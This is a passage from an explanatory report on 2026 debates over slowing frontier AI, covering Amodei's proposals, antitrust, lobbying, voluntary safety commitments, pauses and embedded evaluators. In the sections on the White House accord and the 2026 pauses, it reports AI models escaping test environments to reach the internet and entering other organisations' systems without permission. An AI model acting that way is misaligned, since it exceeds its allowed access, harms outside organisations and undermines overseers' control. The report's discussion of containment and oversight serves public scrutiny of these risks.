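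Amodei argues that a pause by democracies would let an authoritarian state such as China build the most powerful AI first. An agreement with China might prevent that, but each side would have to trust the other. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* asks whether Washington would accept a freeze without confirmation that Beijing was honoring it, and whether Beijing would pause while American firms held a lead. Governments that see AI as a military advantage may refuse a limit even if their own companies want one.

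But the United States has some room to slow down. Amodei estimates that its lead over China is usually six to twelve months. A six-week pause by every American developer would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead, or an eighth of a twelve-month one. Amodei also wants tighter chip export controls to slow China down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, names three bills on the subject that Amodei supports, and agrees that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

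The extra year or two Amodei wants for safety research is longer than the American lead. If only the United States slowed down by that much, China would probably catch up. So the larger part of his plan depends on an agreement with China or on very effective export controls. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argued for talks in September, and Amodei's second essay welcomes an agreement between the two governments that month to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would not limit research, but it could help the two governments learn to share information about accidents.

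### The benefits of AI

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. If he is right about what AI can do, more people will die for every year of delay, and a permanent ban would be a terrible mistake.

Critics of the companies can accept the promise of cures and still ask for a slowdown, because that promise is a good argument against stopping forever but a weak one against waiting 90 days. A delay postpones the benefits, and some people who might have lived will die in the meantime. But losing control of AI could permanently take away those benefits and much else, so how long a delay is worth accepting depends on how much it reduces the chance of disaster. Amodei reasons in much the same way when he argues that the industry should slow down enough to get through the most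 dangerous period safely.

### Influence from the front, and Jacob Coxon's departure

Anthropic has another reason to stay among the leading AI developers, which Amodei calls the "race to the top". A successful company with good safety practices can push others to copy them. For example, when candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

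Within hours of Anthropic promising to admit independent evaluators, Altman promised the same, which is some evidence that setting an example can work. But Amodei concedes that a company at the front also speeds up the whole field, and that the race to the top still works to some extent from further back. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race towards better safety practices. If he is right that even Anthropic's practices are inadequate, the gains in safety don't make up for the faster race to superintelligence. Nobody can observe how fast the industry would have moved without Anthropic, so neither side can prove its case.

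Some of Anthropic's own researchers have stopped believing in it. Jacob Coxon resigned over safety a few days before the September essay. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports Coxon's warning that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the risk above 10% within ten years. His reply makes it hard to dismiss Coxon as a lone pessimist, though Hubinger chose to stay at the company.

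On the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November, Coxon spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters. They wanted to ban recursive self-improvement, while Anthropic wants to limit how fast it proceeds. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, and that some of them thought it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. If those researchers are right, Anthropic has been adding to the danger that Amodei gives as his first reason for slowing down.

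According to VandeHei and Allen, many employees who stayed at OpenAI and Anthropic believed in November that their companies could no longer safely release their strongest internal models, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

### Antitrust law

Prince had said that lawyers would warn banks against agreeing to restrain their lending. AI developers make the same point. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay new products could look like one. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the companies about this legal risk and quotes Anthropic's request that regulators say which kinds of safety cooperation they would permit.

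A company's legal risk from joining a pause depends on how firmly the companies commit to it in advance. Lawfare discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the others stop developing similar models. Researchers then investigate the danger, and work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, the legal risk is small because there is no agreement.

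Lawyers and campaigners disagree about whether AI companies need an antitrust exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller), a lawyer argues that AI companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to several contributors in *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

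In July, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would create a narrow exemption for AI developers to share information about threats. Developers would need much broader permission to agree on how fast to build models.

The law is a fair reason for competitors not to sign a private agreement on release dates, but it does not prevent any of them from delaying a model, admitting evaluators or supporting a bill. The derivatives dealers overcame a similar difficulty in 2005 when their supervisors called them in together, and a government that wanted an AI slowdown could call in the AI developers in the same way.

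### What the companies did about actual bills

Anthropic's positions on legislation have mostly matched its public statements. It supported California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act in 2025 and Illinois's SB 315 in early 2026, which all require developers to be more open about safety. In 2025, Amodei publicly opposed an attempt in Congress to block state AI regulation without passing a federal law to replace it.

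Anthropic has moved towards letting states pass stricter AI laws than the federal government's. Its June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would have left states free to act on matters such as child safety, but not on the specific safety functions that a federal law covered. By November, Amodei wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum standard, with states free to go further in most areas. He also wrote that a company that obeyed the law should still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. His position on state law is now nearly the opposite of that of the subprime lenders, who lobbied for a national law that would have replaced stricter state ones.

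OpenAI's record is less consistent. A year after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, the company opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks, and argued that Congress should address the subject instead. In March 2025 it suggested to the White House that companies that voluntarily cooperated with the federal government should get relief from state AI laws. That August it asked California's governor to treat companies that followed certain federal or European arrangements as meeting the state's requirements. A company that operates everywhere has good reason to prefer one set of rules, but Congress had not passed one, so relief from state law would have left OpenAI with fewer binding limits.

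The contrast is sharper in campaign spending. In August 2025 Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million. It favors a single national AI policy and opposes many state efforts to regulate AI. That November it chose its first target, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

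Bores accused OpenAI's leadership of helping to pay for a campaign against him because he had written a law to regulate its industry. OpenAI replied that the company did not fund Leading the Future and that Brockman was spending his own money. The distinction is legally sound, and an employee's politics can differ from his employer's. But it is less convincing in Brockman's case, because he runs the company with Altman and signed its November statement in favor of limits. His donations can reasonably count as evidence of whether OpenAI would accept a binding law.

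Anthropic has spent money on politics too, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. The donation matches what Amodei asks for in public, and it probably reduced goodwill toward Anthropic in Washington. It doesn't prove that Anthropic's motives are unselfish, since a company would also pay to promote rules that hurt its rivals more than itself.

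### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, thinks Amodei is doing that. On 30 November he called the plan "regulatory capture" and said that large developers could absorb its fixed costs. He added that the rules would not work at all for the many small, specialised models that businesses were adopting.

This is the "raising rivals' costs" argument again. If testing and evaluators cost $20 million a year (an invented figure), that is 0.04% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales and 4% for one with $500 million. The safety benefit might still justify the cost for both companies.

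Amodei answers that the rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier. State bills have similarly tried to protect small developers by exempting those with less than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Lawfare, startups dispute that such exemptions free them from the extra work. VandeHei and Allen add that small models can be dangerous too, especially if users can download them and remove the safeguards.

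Sacks is right that Anthropic could afford these costs more easily than a new competitor trying to reach the frontier. His objection is weaker against the rest of the plan. A power to stop training would most restrict the companies with the most advanced models, including Anthropic, and so would a waiting period before those models could help build their successors. A government that shared his concern could also pay for the testing, which would remove much of the fixed cost.

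### Dave Karpf's objection

Dave Karpf, who studies the manifestos of technology executives, accepts that Amodei means what he writes. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects that the head of a company leading the race should not design its rules. Karpf argues that Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Karpf also thinks that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that Amodei will revise them if they get in the company's way.

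Karpf is most persuasive about embedded evaluators. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, but they work inside banks because the law requires it. Karpf asks who would pay the AI evaluators, and how much. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who earned a fifth of that for similar work at the next desk would eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. David Beim had the same worry about bank examiners, even though they were public employees.

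Karpf also quotes the blogger SE Gyges on METR, the organisation that Amodei names as a possible evaluator. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and is not truly independent, and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. Even weak evaluators could be useful if they were free to publish findings that outsiders could not otherwise learn, but they could not stop Anthropic from doing anything.

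The November essay answers part of this criticism. Amodei now wants the law to require evaluators and to let government or licensed testers block a model, so it is harder to argue that every proposal suits Anthropic. But Karpf's main point still holds. Until Congress acts, Anthropic chooses its own evaluators, and even a sincere chief executive needs oversight from someone who can overrule him.

### Washington's response

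The Trump administration has refused to slow the industry down. It dismissed the September proposal as a hoax, according to Parekh's summary. On 29 September, the leading developers signed the Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House, a voluntary agreement to police themselves. Amodei says the accord encourages steps similar to embedded evaluators.

The administration has intervened against particular models, though. In June it forced Anthropic to take its most capable models off the market for twenty days, and then restricted the release of OpenAI's. This may be one reason Amodei wants a law with a defined process, which he says would avoid arbitrary and secretive decisions. A company that expects the government to block some of its models even without such a law can prefer published rules out of self-interest as well as concern for the public.

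The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on 30 November for a global agreement that humans must always control AI. Hassabis endorsed the call the same day and said he looked forward to working with governments.

VandeHei and Allen reported that the calls for a slowdown had led to no new American laws by 2 December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Huang, who had opposed the September proposal, was due to appear before the Senate Banking Committee the next day. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and will take control in January 2027. Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill, according to Parekh, and some senators want a special committee on AI. Any bill they pass will need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto.

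## Have AI developers kept their voluntary safety commitments?

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, so many of the limits on American developers are voluntary commitments. Developers have mostly kept the promises that were easy to keep and easy to demonstrate. But the leading developers loosened the most demanding one, a promise to stop work on a model they could not make safe. As far as outsiders can tell, none of them had stopped work on a model because of that promise before loosening it.

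| Date | Commitment | Who made it | Main promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Seven companies, later 16 | Testing, security and openness |
| From September 2023 | Companies' own safety frameworks | Anthropic, then OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others | Stronger safeguards for more dangerous models |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | 16 companies, later 20 | A published framework, and no model whose risks are intolerable |
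| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six companies | Four layers of controls and audits |
| December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others | Ten principles for responsible development |

### Scoring the 2023 commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration secured eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies agreed to attack their own models to find dangerous behavior ("red-teaming"), share information about risks, reward outsiders who found flaws, and protect unreleased model weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The companies also agreed to mark AI-made pictures and sound, publish their models' abilities and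 limits, study the risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

Most of these promises didn't specify what would count as keeping them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording. The seventh commitment, for example, became four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A company got one point for a question if documents it had itself published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise.

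The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, did worst with 13%. The six highest scores, all 60% or more, went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on safety: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. There were three questions on this subject, and only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any points. Some of the zeros mean little, because several signatories mostly do not develop models, and a company that protects its weights well may not want to reveal its methods to potential thieves. But the subject is important, and in November 2026 Anthropic gave better protection of its weights as one of two reasons for delaying its next model.

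The study's main limit is that it counts only what companies chose to publish, and only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. A zero can therefore mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept it in private. A high score can also overstate how well a company kept its promises, because researchers who rely on its own documents are unlikely to learn of warnings it ignored. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings raised inside the company, months before its models started breaking into other organisations' computers.

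The scores also can't show what the commitments changed. Some developers were already red-teaming their models before July 2023 and might have continued without signing anything. Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed, so they couldn't compare them with companies that hadn't, as King and Lenox did for the chemical industry's program. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as keeping them, and that companies report publicly on their progress, perhaps after six months.

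### The promise made in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds above which the company would consider a severe risk intolerable, and explain how the company would keep its models below them. Each company also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

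That is much stronger than anything in the 2023 commitments. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its models have crossed them, so a company that sets a high enough threshold will never have to stop.

The promise to publish a framework is easier to check. In March 2025 the evaluation group METR counted 12 companies that had published one, which left eight of the 20 late. Elon Musk's company xAI had published a draft in time for the Paris summit and promised a final version within three months, but took six. A delay of a few months did little harm in itself, but writing a framework takes an AI company little effort, so missing the deadline gave outsiders some reason to doubt that a company would keep the harder part of the promise.

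Whether Google kept its commitments depends partly on how they apply to experimental releases. It opened its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public in March 2025 but published its first safety report on the model some weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google, which had called the early version experimental, replied that it was keeping its commitments. People who use an experimental model face the same risks as those who use a finished one, so the critics had the better argument about safety, even if Google's reading of the text was defensible.

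### How the promise to stop became conditional

Anthropic published the first of the companies' frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set levels of danger and the safeguards required at each. If Anthropic's models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, the company would pause training until the safeguards were sufficient.

The policy had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons, so it released the model under the stricter safeguards of the third level. Shortly before the release, however, it had made that level's security requirements easier to meet by no longer covering theft by sophisticated insiders.

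In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Time reported that under the new version of the policy, the company would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic also promised regular public reports on risk and said it would at least match its competitors' safety work. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that no one would be helped if Anthropic stopped training while others raced ahead.

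Anthropic's other reasons were that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that no single company could achieve the strongest security, and that governments had not stepped in as it had hoped. The argument about rivals is reasonable, and Charles Prince made the same one about takeover loans. The argument about tests is weaker, because inconclusive tests also fail to show that a model is safe, and a cautious company might treat that as a reason to wait.

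OpenAI had made a similar change earlier. Its Preparedness Framework of December 2023 ruled out further development of a model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. A revision in April 2025 added that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase overall risk.

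Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, allowed for pausing development or deployment if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready. In February 2025 the company added that it might adopt the safeguards only if other developers across the field adopted similar ones.

Within about a year, all three companies had made some of their strictest safeguards depend on what rivals did. These clauses are weaker than a full conditional commitment, in which a firm promises to hold back if its rivals verifiably do the same. They let the companies relax these safeguards, but include no offer to stop together and no way to check on one another.

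Suppose four developers use the same safeguard, and each may drop it once any rival releases a similar model without it. If one company drops it, the other three may follow, so the least careful company sets the standard for all four. OpenAI's clause is stricter because the company also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The companies deserve credit for publishing these revisions, because withdrawing a promise openly is better than breaking it in secret. But people who trusted the 2023 policy, including employees who joined Anthropic because of it, had no say in the change. A company can rewrite its own framework at any time, just as the investment banks could leave the SEC's voluntary program.

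### Grades from outside

The Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, asks a panel of outside experts to grade the developers. The December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index covered eight companies and 35 measures, including safety frameworks, testing and whistleblower protection.

| Company | Overall grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
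| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI | D |
| Z.ai | D |
| Meta | D |
| DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |

None of the eight got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI systems more capable than people. The institute campaigns for a slowdown, which may influence what it chooses to measure, although outside experts give the grades. The grades predate Anthropic's February revision and the pauses and incidents of 2026.

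Such grades are more useful for comparing companies than for deciding whether any of them is safe enough. Nolan reports that in November 2026 a coalition organised by another campaign group, the Center for AI Safety, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. That could be true even though Anthropic had the best average in the index.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Amodei signed for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI, Huang for Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Sundar Pichai for Google. The term "super intelligence" in the title is misleading, because it is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

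The text is about a page long. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which reproduces much of it, each company agrees to set up four layers of controls and audits:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also ensures that they do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
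- **An internal checking team.** A team within the company makes sure that the controls work as intended and that somebody fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent organisation assesses whether the controls are working as intended.
- **A committee of the board.** Independent directors receive reports from the other three layers and oversee the repairs.

Banks have long had similar layers, and the design is sensible. Its weakness is that an auditor who checks whether a company's controls work "as intended" can approve them even if the company intended them to do too little. The chemical industry's auditors had the same problem.

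Outsiders could most easily detect a breach of the ban on unintended hacking, because the victim may notice. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed such incidents before they signed. In Anthropic's four cases, Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. The other promises are harder to check from outside, and the four layers contain no number or deadline like those the derivatives dealers accepted in 2005.

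The accord sets no penalty for a breach. Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. A company that broke it could still face legal action under older laws. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers, and several signatories have public shareholders. If one of them told investors that it had an outside auditor when it had none, it might face a fraud case like the one Angelo Mozilo settled. A company that accurately described weak controls would face little risk under these laws.

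The signatories also acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks treated the job as done. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, interpreted the accord as a US decision to stick with self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, which favors small government, Londono (2026) welcomed that approach but thought it left questions about frontier AI unanswered.

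By early December, the developers had made another set of promises. After King Charles III invited AI companies and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland, the Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted ten principles for a "human-centred approach" to AI. Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft were among those that signed, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Checking whether they keep these principles will first require defining what would count as breaking them, as Wang and colleagues did.

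### Pauses and delays in 2026

Several developers also held back some of their work in 2026, which is better evidence than a signature if holding back cost them something.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, Axios reported. A broader pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also introduced a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and from staff use to release.

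OpenAI stopped without waiting for its rivals to do the same, which weakens the claim that competition prevents a developer from stopping even for a week or two. But the pause is poor evidence of OpenAI's sincerity, because almost any company would stop to fix a containment failure before another one led to a lawsuit or a government order. Outsiders also have to rely on OpenAI's own account of what it switched off and what it left running.

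OpenAI also put off selling shares to the public. Sam Altman said it would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions", although the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. Anyone can see whether a company has listed its shares. But a company can build just as fast with private money, so the delay is better evidence of how OpenAI wants to govern itself than of the pace of its research.

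No accident forced Anthropic to delay pretraining its next model by six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay was not a response to a particular incident but was meant "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). He called it a significant concession and said Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic did not demand that competitors wait too. Nine months earlier, it had dropped its promise to pause alone, so it was not bound to delay the model.

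The delay is narrow. Anthropic's current models remain on sale (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026). The delay applies only to pretraining, and the company's other research continues, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). Anthropic can keep improving its existing models and prepare to start pretraining in January.

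METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, losing six weeks of work would be like losing about twelve weeks at the old pace. But even if Anthropic did nothing for six weeks of the year, it would make about as much progress in the other 46 as in 92 weeks at the old pace. The delay could therefore be a real sacrifice for the company and still leave AI advancing much faster than in 2025.

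Outsiders can check very little of this. Only Anthropic knows how firm the November date was, or whether the model would have been ready to start. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, eleven days after the company's shares began trading. The listing does give his statement some weight, because a public company that misleads investors about its main product risks prosecution and lawsuits.

It is also unclear whether the delay cost shareholders anything. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, about twice the rise at the opening, ABC News reports. But the company also disclosed that day that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind some new encryption standards, so investors had at least two pieces of news to react to. The clearer loss is the work that the staff Anthropic is moving to safety and security, including several senior leaders,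 would otherwise have done.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz partly agrees, but says that at other times it has not made such sacrifices, and that it has sometimes been forced into decisions in ways outsiders could not easily see.

Amodei confirmed that Anthropic had recently pushed back its schedule for releasing frontier models, according to VandeHei and Allen. Even an insincere company might have done this if many of its own employees thought the strongest models unsafe to release. It would also have faced lawsuits if a model caused harm, and the government had already forced Anthropic to withdraw its most capable models in June. Anthropic could still use a model internally while delaying its release, and outsiders cannot tell whether it had one ready.

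| Restraint | Unilateral or conditional | What an outsider can check | Did an incident force it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause of some reinforcement learning, August | Unilateral | Only OpenAI's announcement | It followed a series of incidents with OpenAI's agents |
| OpenAI's pause of frontier training and evaluation, 20 September to 1 October | Unilateral | Only OpenAI's account | Yes |
| Anthropic's delay to pretraining, November to January | Unilateral | Very little without access to the company | No, according to Amodei |
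| Anthropic's later release dates | Unilateral | That no model has come out, but not whether one was ready | Not a known incident, though fear of one may have played a part |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Unilateral | Whatever the evaluators publish | No, but OpenAI's incidents helped prompt the plan |

### Embedded evaluators in practice

Embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access, could fill some of the gaps in the third column. They could see when a training run started, how many people had moved to safety work, and whether staff observed the 14-day wait before using a new model to help build the next. Amodei writes that Anthropic committed to the idea "voluntarily and unilaterally" in September and has begun working with such evaluators.

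METR's study of Anthropic's pace gives some idea of what this kind of access can achieve. Anthropic invited METR's researchers to review internal data and interview staff, and they concluded that much of the acceleration came from AI helping with the work. Outsiders could hardly have found this out. It is a good sign that METR published the finding, which was awkward for a company that was calling for a slowdown.

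But METR was measuring the speed of Anthropic's research, not whether the company had kept its safety promises. An evaluator who found a broken promise would be in a harder position and would lack a bank examiner's legal backing. Unless evaluators have a guaranteed right to publish their findings, the company could ask them to leave before the public learned about the broken promise.

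## How well does the comparison between banks and AI developers hold?

In 2026, critics of the AI companies cited the 2008 crash, a retired banker cited the financial reforms of the 1930s to argue for letting AI companies police themselves, and Amodei cited bank supervisors as a model for his evaluators. Such arguments rest on three claims: that self-regulation failed in finance, that firms asked for rules and kept selling, and that a crash in AI investment could spread as the mortgage crash did. Evidence for one claim does little to support the others. For example, investors could be ruined even if AI models proved safe, and a model could do great harm while share prices were rising.

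### Who makes the comparison

Steele (2026) accepts that self-regulatory organisations, industry bodies that set rules for their own members, could be one piece of AI regulation but "never the entire thing". In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, written on 23 September for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, he fears a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. *The Perils of Self-Regulation*, in Cornell Policy Review, adds that banks also once asked for trust, assuring regulators that complex products such as credit default swaps were well managed.

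The second claim is closer to the argument of *Fear Itself* (Wilkins, 2026), a reply to Amodei's September essay, published by the same institute two days later. Wilkins thinks the risks are real but is sceptical of the companies, because talk of human extinction can draw attention away from nearer harms and companies can use "safety" to shield themselves from competitors.

*The Price of Deregulation*, a December 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, combines the first claim with the third. It criticizes Washington for asking AI companies to police themselves while weakening its oversight of the banks that take on some of those companies' risk.

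Others see parts of financial oversight as a model for AI. Gruver (2026), in *FDR's lesson for AI regulation*, argues that supervised self-regulation has worked for American brokers since 1934. Amodei writes that embedded evaluators have a "precedent in the banking industry" and would make it possible to verify a company's promises. The precedent is less encouraging than he implies, since dozens of resident examiners at Citibank misjudged the commitments that left the bank with $25 billion of mortgage bonds.

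| Claim | How well the record of 2008 supports it | What it would recommend for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation failed | Well for voluntary supervision, less well for banking as a whole | Binding rules that somebody outside the company enforces |
| Firms asked for rules and kept selling | Thinly: one private request from a bank, and a campaign by insurers | Judging companies by what they do and which bills they support |
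| A crash could spread | Well, where banks hold the assets with borrowed money | Limits on debt, and a plan for failures |

### Which kind of self-regulation failed?

Several agencies supervised American banks before 2008, so the banks did not simply regulate themselves. The SEC's program for investment banks was voluntary and failed, but the compulsory supervision of Citigroup also did badly. A law can give supervisors the power to compel a firm, but it does not by itself make them use that power.

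Gruver recommends as a model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body of American brokers that works under the SEC. According to the Cato Institute, such organisations can investigate and fine their members and shut firms out of the market. The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't give anyone powers nearly as broad over AI companies.

As evidence that the model works, Gruver says American capital markets have flourished while Europe's have struggled under central regulation. This is weak evidence, because the two economies differ in many other ways. FINRA, newly formed from two older bodies, was also in place when the crash came, though it regulated brokers, and the worst decisions were about mortgage lending and the borrowing of whole banking groups. Gruver says the SEC keeps its distance and lets the industry lead, but the Cato Institute describes the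 SEC gradually taking over more of the decisions. If Cato is right, the government deserves some of the credit that Gruver gives to self-regulation.

Thomas (2026) reports in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that Google, Demis Hassabis and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent all favored a body of this type by July. Thomas's own design would require every frontier developer to join. A government agency would approve the body's rules and could write a rule itself if the body failed to produce an adequate one. The board would have more independent members than industry members, as FINRA's does (12 to 10). Staff would examine both the models that companies release and those they use only internally.

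Thomas would pay technical staff about $1 million a year, funded by a charge on companies that supply computing power. The salary would address Dave Karpf's worry that a badly paid evaluator will end up applying for a job at Anthropic. Thomas concedes that Congress could give an ordinary agency the same money and freedom, but says it never does. Law professor Kevin Frazier likewise argues that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks of advanced AI or judging the companies' safeguards, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026).

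Steele and Thomas disagree less than their labels suggest, because Thomas's body would have a public supervisor above it. The record of 2008 is strong evidence against the AI industry's present arrangements. Lawfare points out that the Frontier Model Forum, to which nearly all the main developers belong, lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. The 2008 record is much weaker evidence against a compulsory body with penalties. But Thomas admits that established companies would have an interest in setting the limits of membership to suit themselves, which is the danger Steele has in mind.

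### Could an AI crash spread?

*After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) sets out the third claim in most detail. In March 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together expected to spend about $700 billion that year on data centers and other investments. J.P. Morgan analysts estimated that the industry would need $650 billion in annual revenue to justify five years of such building, while Bain & Company estimated $2 trillion. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13 billion and Anthropic's was $4 billion, but by March each was reporting revenue at a yearly rate of about $19 billion.

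Ramzanali distinguishes a burst bubble that mainly hurts one industry from a crash that hurts the whole economy. The internet bubble of the 1990s was closer to the first kind. American shares lost $8.3 trillion in value when it burst, and a recession followed in 2001, but the banking system survived. Subprime bonds were worth far less than that, but heavily indebted banks held so many of them that American households lost $17 trillion of wealth in the crisis that followed. How far an AI crash would spread therefore depends less on the size of the boom than on who has lent the money and how much of it the lenders have borrowed.

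The large companies funded much of the early AI spending with their own cash, which made the boom look more like that of the 1990s. Borrowing has since grown, and some of it is private credit, which comes from investment funds instead of banks or the public bond market. The funds' investors include pension schemes and life insurers, but the funds may also borrow from banks, as they did after 2013 when lending for corporate takeovers moved from banks to the funds. A loss on a data center could therefore reach a bank through its loans to a fund, without appearing in the bank's own list of AI loans.

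The companies also own parts of one another. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends all of it on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, paid for with its own money. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer. Ramzanali calls this circular financing and thinks a problem at one company could spread quickly to the rest.

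Several groups treat the spread of AI losses to banks as certain. New Consensus, for example, writes that these losses "will cascade into the banking system". The evidence shows that this is a real possibility but can't establish that it will happen, because much of the lending is private and outsiders can't total it. That secrecy is one of the better reasons for concern.

Even a severe crash would not show whether Amodei is right about dangerous models. Ramzanali expects that companies short of money would cut research. That might slow the development of such models, but the companies might cut safety research too.

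### Would the government rescue AI companies?

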